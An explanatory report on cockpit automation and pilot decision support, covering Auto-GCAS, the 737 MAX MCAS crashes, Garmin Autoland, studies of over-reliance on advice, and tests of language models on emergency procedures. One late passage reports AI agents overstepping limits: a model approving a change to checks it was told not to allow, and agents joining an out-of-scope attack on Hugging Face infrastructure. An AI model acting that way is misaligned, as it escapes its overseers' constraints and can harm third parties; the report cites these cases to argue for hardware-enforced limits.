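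All A350s and A380s have this mode, but only 31% of the A320 family and 33% of A330s were flying with it in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's air traffic research programme, projected that automatic responses on all aircraft would be more consistent and safer than manual ones. The radar study compared aircraft families, operators and countries of registration, but didn't separate aircraft that had the automatic mode from those that didn't.

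### Auto-GCAS and the last few seconds before the ground

An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted "Two recover" over the radio three times, but the student couldn't hear it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force had fitted to the jet, then rolled it upright, pulled it into a 5 g climb and levelled it off. Shapiro recounts the incident for the Air Force in *Point of Recovery*.

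The system continuously predicts where the aircraft would go if it rolled its wings level and pulled up now, and compares that escape path with a stored map of the terrain. Developers build the prediction from simulator or test flights of the manoeuvre, as the FAA VAIL Project describes. The system acts only when the escape path has almost no margin left above the ground. If it extended the aircraft's current path in a straight line instead, it would go off every time a pilot dived at a target.

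How long it can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. For an aircraft at speed *v* in a dive of angle *γ*, pulling *n* times the force of gravity, a rough formula for the height lost while levelling out is

height lost ≈ *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*)

In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, a jet loses about 470 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. The pull-up can therefore wait until less than three seconds before impact, and very few pilots who intend to recover will have left it that late. A 2 g pull-up would need about 1,870 metres and have to start more than ten seconds before impact, when a conscious pilot might still be planning to recover.

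The designers set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not put the jet out of control or beyond its limits, and it must leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation. After recovering the jet, it returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says the pilot can override the system.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Warning systems came first but didn't solve this problem. They have saved many lives, according to the FAA VAIL Project, but they don't work when a pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to control the aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) also note that pilots often ignore or switch off systems that give false alarms, in *14 CFR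 Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a report for the FAA on bringing Auto GCAS to small civil aircraft.

The official counts of lives saved vary a little. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) lists 11 F-16s saved since 2014 and three incidents involving F-22s, with 15 lives saved in total. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, considers only one definite. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, which matches the F-16 part of the Mobility Forum count. Lockheed Martin claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

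Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The testing was also unusually thorough. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those were independent trials, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence, at least in the conditions the Air Force tested.

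More air forces are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. The US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. Israel's F-16s will get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Civil aircraft are a harder case because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues tested a version on a small aircraft over 53 flights and found few needless activations, partly because the computer could choose among several escape paths. A gentle pull may therefore limit the system less than the formula suggests. The team also found critical deficiencies in the software.

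### MCAS and two crashes from one kind of sensor fault

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings add lift that pushes the nose higher, and the control column feels lighter than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

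MCAS activated when it received a high reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended the function to lower speeds. This limit applied to each activation, and there was no limit on the total movement. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still read high.

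Boeing didn't describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or training. It reasoned that a crew would recognise any malfunction as a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing checklist, in which pilots cut power to the trim motor and turn a wheel by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

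Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A replacement sensor on the left side read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the trim motor and landed safely, but their maintenance entry left out much of what had happened.

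On the next flight, a stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in all. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, that sensor's miscalibration, the lack of information about MCAS for pilots, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and weaknesses in maintenance and crew coordination.

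Boeing and the FAA then told crews to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

**Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302** left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew countered with electric trim and then cut power to the trim motor, so a third MCAS command had no effect. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser stopped the pilots from turning the trim wheel by hand. About two and a half minutes later the electric trim was working again, which suggests that the crew had restored its power to get the nose up. MCAS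 activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that the repeated MCAS commands were the most probable cause of the crash. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the investigators had written too little about how the crew handled speed and thrust. The investigators also attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought the sensor had hit an object, probably a bird.

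The FAA let the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and its stabiliser movement is limited so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling on the column. Pilots now get simulator training and a description of the system.

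### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified in May 2020, is for emergencies in which the pilot can't fly. It picks an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Anyone on board can start it with a button, which passengers on one recently approved model can reach from several places in the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). It can also start by itself, for example when the cabin loses pressure (which can make a pilot pass out) or the pilot stops responding. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

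Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. FLYING Magazine reported that the operator's chief executive told CBS that Autoland activated on its own after the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The aircraft landed itself near Denver and nobody was hurt.

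The operator says both pilots stayed conscious and capable throughout, as Aviation A2Z (2025) reported while US authorities were reviewing the event. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The operator cited cloud, icing and mountains as reasons. In early reports, the pilots were assumed to have passed out, and Autoland's automated radio message had announced an incapacitated pilot.

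The flight was a real test of the landing, but it tested the trigger poorly. The system activated on low cabin pressure because that can mean the crew is unconscious, but these pilots were conscious. The mistake did no harm because they could have cancelled at any time, and landing soon was a sensible response to the pressure loss anyway.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and this was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability must come from testing and certification.

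### What separated the successes from the failures

The biggest difference between Auto-GCAS and MCAS is how much danger the aircraft was already in when the system acted. Auto-GCAS acts when a crash is seconds away, so even an imperfect recovery is an improvement. MCAS acted on aircraft that were flying normally apart from a bad sensor, and it created the emergency. A high threshold for acting means some rescues are missed, which is why the order of the Auto-GCAS rules matters. Boeing's redesign also raised the threshold for MCAS, which now does nothing when its two sensors disagree. Doing nothing is safe in that case because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without MCAS, but it isn't safe for Autoland if the pilot really is unconscious.

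The size and duration of the action mattered too. An Auto-GCAS recovery is one short manoeuvre, after which the system hands back control. The original MCAS could repeat a large movement indefinitely in response to the same bad reading, and each repetition reduced the aircraft's height and took up more of the crew's attention.

An override is useful only to the extent that the crew can use it. The Lion Air crew had working cutoff switches but no description of the system they needed to stop. The Ethiopian crew had the instructions and used the switches, but still couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. Disclosure alone might therefore not have saved the two 737s. In the King Air, the pilots knew what was flying the aircraft and had time to decide whether to let it continue. A designer has to test the override with the speed, noise and competing alarms that the original fault would produce.

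TCAS had a different weakness. At Überlingen, its orders would have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed, but one crew followed a conflicting instruction from the air traffic controller, whom they were used to obeying. A cockpit adviser can run into the same problem whenever a controller, an airline dispatcher or a checklist contradicts it, so the crew needs to know beforehand which one takes priority. The radar data also suggest that designers of a system that can't move the controls should plan for slow and weak responses, even to a one-word order.

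## Presenting advice so that pilots can still disagree

Pilots respond too weakly or too late to many TCAS orders and refuse some of them, so a designer can't assume that a crew will follow good advice. Crews also follow bad advice. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or incomplete, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance lowers *d*, the rate of caught errors, in the formula for comparing advice with automatic action, and under-reliance raises *r*, the rate of rejected or late responses.

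Making pilots more suspicious of all advice would lead them to follow less incorrect advice, but also to reject more correct advice. The goal, by the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), is for people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Their ability to do this depends partly on how the advice is presented.

### A finished answer or the facts behind it

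Many airlines teach a routine called FOR-DEC, which the Kairós product is named after. Pilots using it consider the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits of each option before they decide. The dash in FOR-DEC stands for a pause to reflect before the decision.

Recommendation-centred support presents a finished answer, such as "Airport B", which is the fourth step of the routine. The crew then tends to reason backward, looking for problems with B, instead of forward from the facts to a choice. Reasoning backward can be quick, but a pilot who checks B against the screen is unlikely to find a problem that the screen doesn't show. The main alternative is continuous support, which keeps the relevant facts in view throughout the flight and leaves the answer to the pilot.

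Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these approaches with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet that showed a map and a table of nearby airports. There were four versions of the software, and eight pilots used each one:

- **No AI.** The table appeared only in an emergency, with no ranking or highlights.
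- **Recommendations.** In an emergency, the software ranked the airports and marked up to three. Yellow and red cells showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- **Continuous support.** The table was also available in normal flight, with coloured cells for possible problems such as a wet runway. The highlights changed to suit the emergency, but the software never ranked the airports.
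- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, but it used so many criteria that its rankings were about as hard to trace as a neural network's.

Every pilot faced the same three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The software favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software favoured Casablanca, and 31 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight without AI, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer. The researchers had expected resistance because four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would rather go to Faro or back to Tenerife.

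The third scenario was designed to include a problem the software would miss. A power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which had good weather and good ground connections to Hamburg. But the software did not account for traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table and had encouraged them to consider other factors. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

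| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Some rows don't add up to eight because three pilots chose Berlin for other reasons, such as the shorter distance. Two of those three had no AI, so the good result of the group without AI was partly luck. Pilots with both kinds of support thought of traffic as often as pilots with no AI.

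The groups were very small. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to fall into the trap as pilots without AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39. A one-sided exact test gave *p* = 0.02. The risk was four times as high with continuous support (interval 0.56 to 28) and three times as high with both (0.39 to 23), but neither increase was statistically significant. The most useful comparison for a designer is between recommendations alone and recommendations with continuous support. Six of eight pilots fell into the trap with recommendations alone, compared with three of eight with both, and the same one-sided test gave *p* = 0.16. A study would need roughly 30 pilots per group to have a good chance of confirming a difference that large.

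In the recommendations group, three pilots set the recommendations aside and came up with their own options, and the only two who thought of traffic were among them. This gives some further support to the idea that forward reasoning helps, although those pilots may simply have been more careful to begin with. The experiment also can't show whether a second pilot would have caught the mistake.

Leaving out the recommendation didn't remove all the bias, because a highlight can also act as a small recommendation. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wetness in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots who saw the red cell also judged the runway acceptable but found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot who had continuous support said the colour was why Hanover had started to look attractive.

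### Stating the condition or commanding the action

An older experiment tested a similar choice for aircraft icing. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, most of them with ice on the wing or the tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Wing and tail ice can call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong command is dangerous.

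The status and command displays both helped pilots when they were right, and both left pilots worse off than no aid when they were wrong. Wrong information did more harm when it came from the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots can check what a status display reports. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, so a pilot who read "ice on the tail" could compare that with what the aircraft was doing.

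*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports stall rates from the same experiment, without separating the two displays. Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. The aid was right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, these rates average to a stall rate of about 39%, worse than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without it.

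Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for most high-risk uses, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for problems such as a stall, where a pilot must respond at once and a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action. Pilots usually have minutes to choose an airport, so the diversion assistant should mostly show status.

### Before the emergency or during it

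Continuous support lets pilots plan before anything goes wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' heart attack scenario, several pilots had already noted Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened. Pilots with both continuous support and recommendations could use the recommendation to confirm their plan. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone (95% interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster).

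After the engine failure, pilots were faster with all three AI versions than with no AI. They saved an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The intervals were wide here too, and the one for recommendations just included zero. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, the versions didn't differ significantly.

Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support in any scenario. They seem to have spent the time they saved checking an answer they weren't ready for.

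Planning ahead has limits. Pilots took several minutes to secure the failed engine, and in that time the aircraft moved and what they knew about nearby airports went out of date. In the Hamburg scenario, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, which wasn't what they needed. Keeping the assistant on the screen during routine flights still makes sense, so that crews already know what its columns mean when something goes wrong.

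### One option or several

Pilots who are shown several options may not compare them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pilots dealing with a passenger's heart attack often looked only at the first row and checked whether anything ruled it out. The order of a list therefore matters most when time is short. Any order favours some options, and sorting by flying time favours the nearest airport.

Most prototypes show a ranked list. The best documented is the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been developing since 2021. It grew out of the pilot interviews by Würfel and colleagues. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, describes how it handles a diversion:

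1. The system detects a technical fault and shows how it affects the flight and what the crew now needs from an airport.
2. It lists the airports, each with an overall rating and six coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations.
3. A pilot who taps an airport sees the individual values behind the icons.

According to *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024), IPAS is meant to support the facts, options and risks steps of FOR-DEC. But its overall rating already combines those steps into something close to a decision, so a hurried pilot could read the rating and ignore the icons. IPAS is still a research demonstrator, but *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) reports that pilots found it helpful for making decisions and liked the information gathering, the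 extra analysis of options and the structure it provided.

A separate DLR prototype lets the crew change how it ranks airports. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, tested it with seven two-pilot crews whose wing flaps had jammed after take-off. It initially gave equal weight to distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway and crosswind, and the pilots could adjust the weights. The pilots valued being able to understand the ranking and reported a very low workload, averaging 7 on a scale of 0 to 100. However, the fault wasn't urgent, and there was no comparison group without the tool.

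The European project HARVIS designed an assistant to rank several options and give the benefits and drawbacks of each. Eight pilots who tried it also liked the idea, but Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) concluded in *HARVIS* that the interface needed more work before it would reduce workload.

Pilots' approval is useful to a designer, but it doesn't show that a design is safe. None of these three projects reports a test like the Hanover scenario, in which the advice looked good but left out something important. Editable weights wouldn't have helped there, because a pilot can't adjust the weight of a factor the software doesn't include.

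### Showing confidence as it changes

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell from that figure when it is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw continuous updates of the system's confidence. The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

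*Engaging with AI* (2025) found something similar outside the cockpit. Participants first worked with plain AI suggestions, then with an added feature such as the AI's confidence or a detailed explanation. Those who saw the AI's confidence followed its suggestions more when they were right and less when they were wrong. Those who saw detailed explanations relied on the AI about as much as before, even though they found the explanations helpful. Practice may explain some of the improvement in the confidence group, but the explanation group had the same practice and didn't improve in the same way.

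These benefits depend on calibration: a system showing 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration is hard to establish for rare emergencies. A confidence figure also covers only what the system takes into account, so software that ignored traffic could have been 95% confident in Hanover. Showing the uncertainty in individual facts is often more useful to a crew. For example, the system could show the age of a forecast or how much the landing distance would grow if the runway were wetter than reported.

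### Explanations, delays and a required first answer

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a recommendation is enough to keep people alert. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research linking stronger over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations, which is discouraging for a tool that crews will use in emergencies.

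An explanation for pilots should therefore be quick to check. A pilot can compare "runway margin 200 metres" with the airport chart, but can't do that with "suitability score 87". Of Zhang and colleagues' 32 pilots, 17 wondered what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had made a particular recommendation. IPAS similarly gives pilots small pieces of the calculation that they can interpret with their own knowledge.

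Ternus tested the effect of extra explanation with 18 pilots, using a version of IPAS for normal flight. Pilots given more explanation didn't differ significantly from the other group in how far they trusted the system, but in the second session they were more likely to feel they had enough information to judge how much trust was appropriate. Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, reached the same conclusion by comparing two IPAS interfaces. This is encouraging, but pilots who feel able to judge a system may still miss its mistakes.

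The software can also make people think before they see its recommendation, by delaying it or requiring them to choose first. *AI Watchdog* concludes that such methods, called cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment with 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions of the method failed to reduce the AI's influence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating, and that too much interruption can increase mental load and hurt performance.

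Simply delaying the AI's advice seems a poor fit for a cockpit, because it takes time and gives the crew nothing useful while they wait. Asking the crew for their own answer first is more promising if the facts are already on the screen. Some of the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study suggested this. One compared it to the way a captain should ask for the first officer's view before giving an opinion, since a first officer who hears the captain's choice first may just agree. No experiment has yet tested showing the facts and asking for the crew's answer first with airline crews. Crews must also be able to skip this step in a real emergency.

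### Voice, screen and silence

Pilots already have a lot to look at, so Bragg and colleagues proposed spreading information across sight, hearing and touch. A test of vibrating cues with 24 pilots gave promising results. Sound can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere, but it doesn't last and can cover a radio call. It also works poorly for comparing three airports on five criteria. The assistant should use speech for a short alert or a deadline, and the screen for anything the crew needs to compare or reread.

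Timing matters as much as wording. During the first minutes of an engine failure, the crew is controlling the aircraft and securing the engine, and an airport comparison would distract them. The display can also omit routine facts. One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study complained that a column reporting visibility of ten kilometres or more added nothing.

But a pilot may take a quiet assistant to mean that nothing is wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on a flight-simulator experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded correctly much less often than those who had only the instruments. If an assistant loses its weather feed, it should display a warning instead of continuing to show the last report as if it were current.

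### A screen and a spoken message for the engine failure

For the imagined airliner, these findings suggest a design with three stages. In cruise, the assistant shows a short table of nearby airports. When the engine fails, it recalculates the landing distances but doesn't speak. Once the pilots have secured the engine, the pilot monitoring opens the diversion page and sees this (the figures are again invented):

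| Airport | Flying time | Runway to spare | Fuel on landing | Weather | Choice stays open for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 min | 200 m, wet; 50 m if wetter than reported | 5.9 t | Low cloud, gusty crosswind | 70 min |
| B | 31 min | 1,400 m, dry | 5.4 t | Clear | 60 min |
| C | 52 min | 2,000 m, dry | 4.5 t | Clear; fog forecast in 70 min | 18 min |

A line below the table reads: "Not included: traffic, company preference, conditions on board. Fog forecast 40 minutes old."

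The assistant then says: "Three airports in reach. Airport C closes in eighteen minutes. Traffic not checked."

The last column shows how long the crew could hold before losing each option, if they burn 40 kilograms of fuel a minute while holding and want to land with at least 3 tonnes. Airport C has the earliest deadline because the flight there takes 52 minutes and the fog is due in 70.

The assistant shows its ranking only after the pilots have discussed the table and marked a provisional choice. It also shows the strongest point against that choice. If they mark A, the screen shows "Assistant ranks B first. B has 1,200 metres more runway to spare and is 13 minutes further." If they mark B, it shows "Assistant also ranks B first. A is 13 minutes closer. Is A suitable?"

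The reasons for the main choices are:

- **Facts before the ranking.** This encourages the crew to reason forward, with support while they do it.
- **Sorted by flying time.** The crew has to land at the nearest suitable airport, so this order matches the question they need to answer. It does favour A, which is one reason to put the runway margin in the next column.
- **No red for Airport A.** Its runway is short but long enough. The assistant reserves red for values that break a hard limit, because a warning colour on an acceptable value can push pilots towards a worse airport.
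- **A range instead of a confidence score.** "50 m if wetter than reported" tells the crew what could go wrong and what to ask the controller about.
- **A list of what is missing.** Zhang and colleagues gave pilots only a general warning that the AI used nothing outside the table, and 13 of the 24 who had AI support still chose Hanover without considering traffic. Naming the missing factors next to the table might work better, particularly if the assistant also mentions traffic aloud.
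- **An objection even when the assistant agrees.** The crew and the assistant have used the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is right.
- **A short spoken message.** It gives the one deadline and the most important gap in the data, without naming a preferred airport.

The page also has a "show ranking now" button. If there is smoke in the cabin, the pilots can press it and see the assistant's first choice immediately, without marking their own. They are then more likely to accept a wrong answer, but a slow decision could be more dangerous.

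## Choosing and testing the model behind the advice

Much of the diversion page can run on ordinary software that uses formulas to calculate landing distances, flying times and fuel on arrival, and gives the same answer every time. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps with tasks that formulas handle badly, such as matching an odd combination of warnings to the right page of a manual or answering a pilot's question in plain words. But it can leave out a step or produce a false statement that sounds certain. The developer has to find out how common these errors are and design the system to limit their effects.

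### From the aircraft's data to the screen

After the engine failure, a workable design would go through five steps:

1. **Receive the data.** The aircraft sends engine readings, fuel, position and warning messages to the assistant over a link that carries data in one direction only. Weather reports arrive separately by radio.
2. **Search the approved manuals.** The assistant finds the checklist for a failed right engine and the landing-distance tables for this aircraft. Ordinary software does the arithmetic.
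3. **Draft the advice.** The language model gets the readings, the calculated figures and the manual passages, and writes the short notes and the spoken message.
4. **Check the draft against fixed rules.** A separate program with no AI in it compares each number with the calculated table and each checklist step with the approved text. It rejects a draft that recommends a runway shorter than the landing distance.
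5. **Show the advice, or admit that there is none.** If the search finds no matching procedure, two sensors disagree or the draft fails the check, the screen shows "No reliable advice for this fault" with the reason and the original warnings.

The last step shouldn't depend on a confidence rating from the model, because that rating would also be generated text. A developer can test for a missing procedure or a failed check.

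The manual search matters because a model's training data stops at a fixed date. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) notes that models can lack information about recent airworthiness directives, the orders in which regulators require changes to an aircraft type. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts the manuals into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question.

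A search by meaning can return the page for a different version of the aircraft, or only the first half of a checklist. Looking up the checklist by the warning's code and displaying all of it word for word is safer. The model can then answer questions about the checklist without rewriting it.

### Why a one-way link is stronger than an instruction

If a developer instead connects the assistant in both directions and instructs the model never to send a command, that instruction is only part of the text that affects the model's output, and other text could outweigh it.

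*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software work. Claude Opus 5.5 was responsible for a project's tests and had been instructed not to allow any change to them. One check was wrong, and a colleague who wanted to release the software that night asked for approval to switch it off. The model refused to disable the whole test, then approved a narrower change that removed only the faulty check. It did this three times. The exception was harmless and even sensible, but that kind of exception is a worry in a cockpit, where loading the route to Airport B might look like a harmless favour to a busy crew.

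The same paper describes a worse case from July 2026. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had recognised this was out of scope.

An assistant with a receive-only link can't send a command to the aircraft, whatever its model generates. Many airliners already have suitable wiring. Under the common ARINC 429 standard, each pair of wires has one transmitter, and the other equipment on it can only receive. An engineer can verify this by inspecting the wiring, whereas no inspection of a model can establish that it will never try to send a command. The protection also remains in place after a software update or if the assistant is hacked.

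One-way protection has to cover every route between the tablet and the aircraft, though. A tablet that receives engine data over a one-way link but exchanges flight plans wirelessly with the flight management system can still send data to the aircraft. A one-way link also doesn't prevent bad advice.

### Working offline and within seconds

An airliner over an ocean may have a slow connection or none, and an electrical fault can cut the connection just when the crew needs help. The model therefore has to run on board. That rules out most of the strongest models, which run in their developers' data centres, unless a developer agrees to supply a copy. The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Airbus (2026) says it is exploring AI models on board aircraft with Mistral, for example for automatic object recognition.

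Size also limits where a model can run. A model with 122 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 61 gigabytes of memory just to store them, even when each is compressed to four bits. A pilot's tablet has less memory than that, so a model of this size would need its own computer on the aircraft.

The advantage of working offline is that the model stays the same until the airline changes it, so pilots fly with the version that passed the tests. The manuals still need regular updates on the ground.

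How much the model can reason before it answers depends on how fast it generates text. If the on-board computer generates 50 tokens (word fragments) per second, a spoken message of 25 tokens takes half a second, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand add 40 seconds. The assistant should therefore use ordinary software to keep the airport table up to date throughout the flight, show the table immediately, and add the model's notes when they are ready. If the notes aren't ready by a fixed deadline, the crew gets the table without them.

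Wu and colleagues tested six models at two reasoning settings, and five of them had overall teamwork scores 2.7 to 5.7 points lower with less reasoning.

### How often models complete an emergency procedure

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test so far. It uses simulated cockpits for two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44-180. Its 73 emergency tasks are based on the manufacturers' handbooks and cover engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that won't extend.

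The model acts as pilot monitoring. It reads instruments and sets switches through software commands, while an imaginary captain flies. A run counts as a full success only if the model achieves every goal and never breaks a safety rule along the way. Putting a switch back later doesn't cancel a violation. Each of 12 models tried every task three times, which gave 2,628 runs. These are five of the results:

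| Model | Full success | Success in all three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (best open-weight model) | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight, lowest score) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The gap between the first two columns shows how much a model varies from run to run. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 72.6% chance of success on every run of every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only 38% of tasks. It did so on 53.4% because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. But many of its mistakes came from inconsistency rather than gaps in knowledge. In 88% of cases where it left out a required step, it carried out that step in another run of the same task.

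Two thirds of the failed runs achieved all the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other steps undone. In one, a model restored electrical power after a fire but left the standby battery off. Another 32% of the failed runs missed a critical goal, and about 1% completed the task but broke a safety rule.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 259 safety constraints, each traceable to a handbook clause, which shows that a manual can be turned into fixed rules that a program can check. One forbids opening the cabin vents until an electrical fire is out. But a checker that only blocks forbidden actions would have missed most of the failures, because 1,308 of the 1,604 failed runs broke no safety rule but left something undone. The assistant's checker therefore also has to compare the draft with the complete checklist and flag what is missing.

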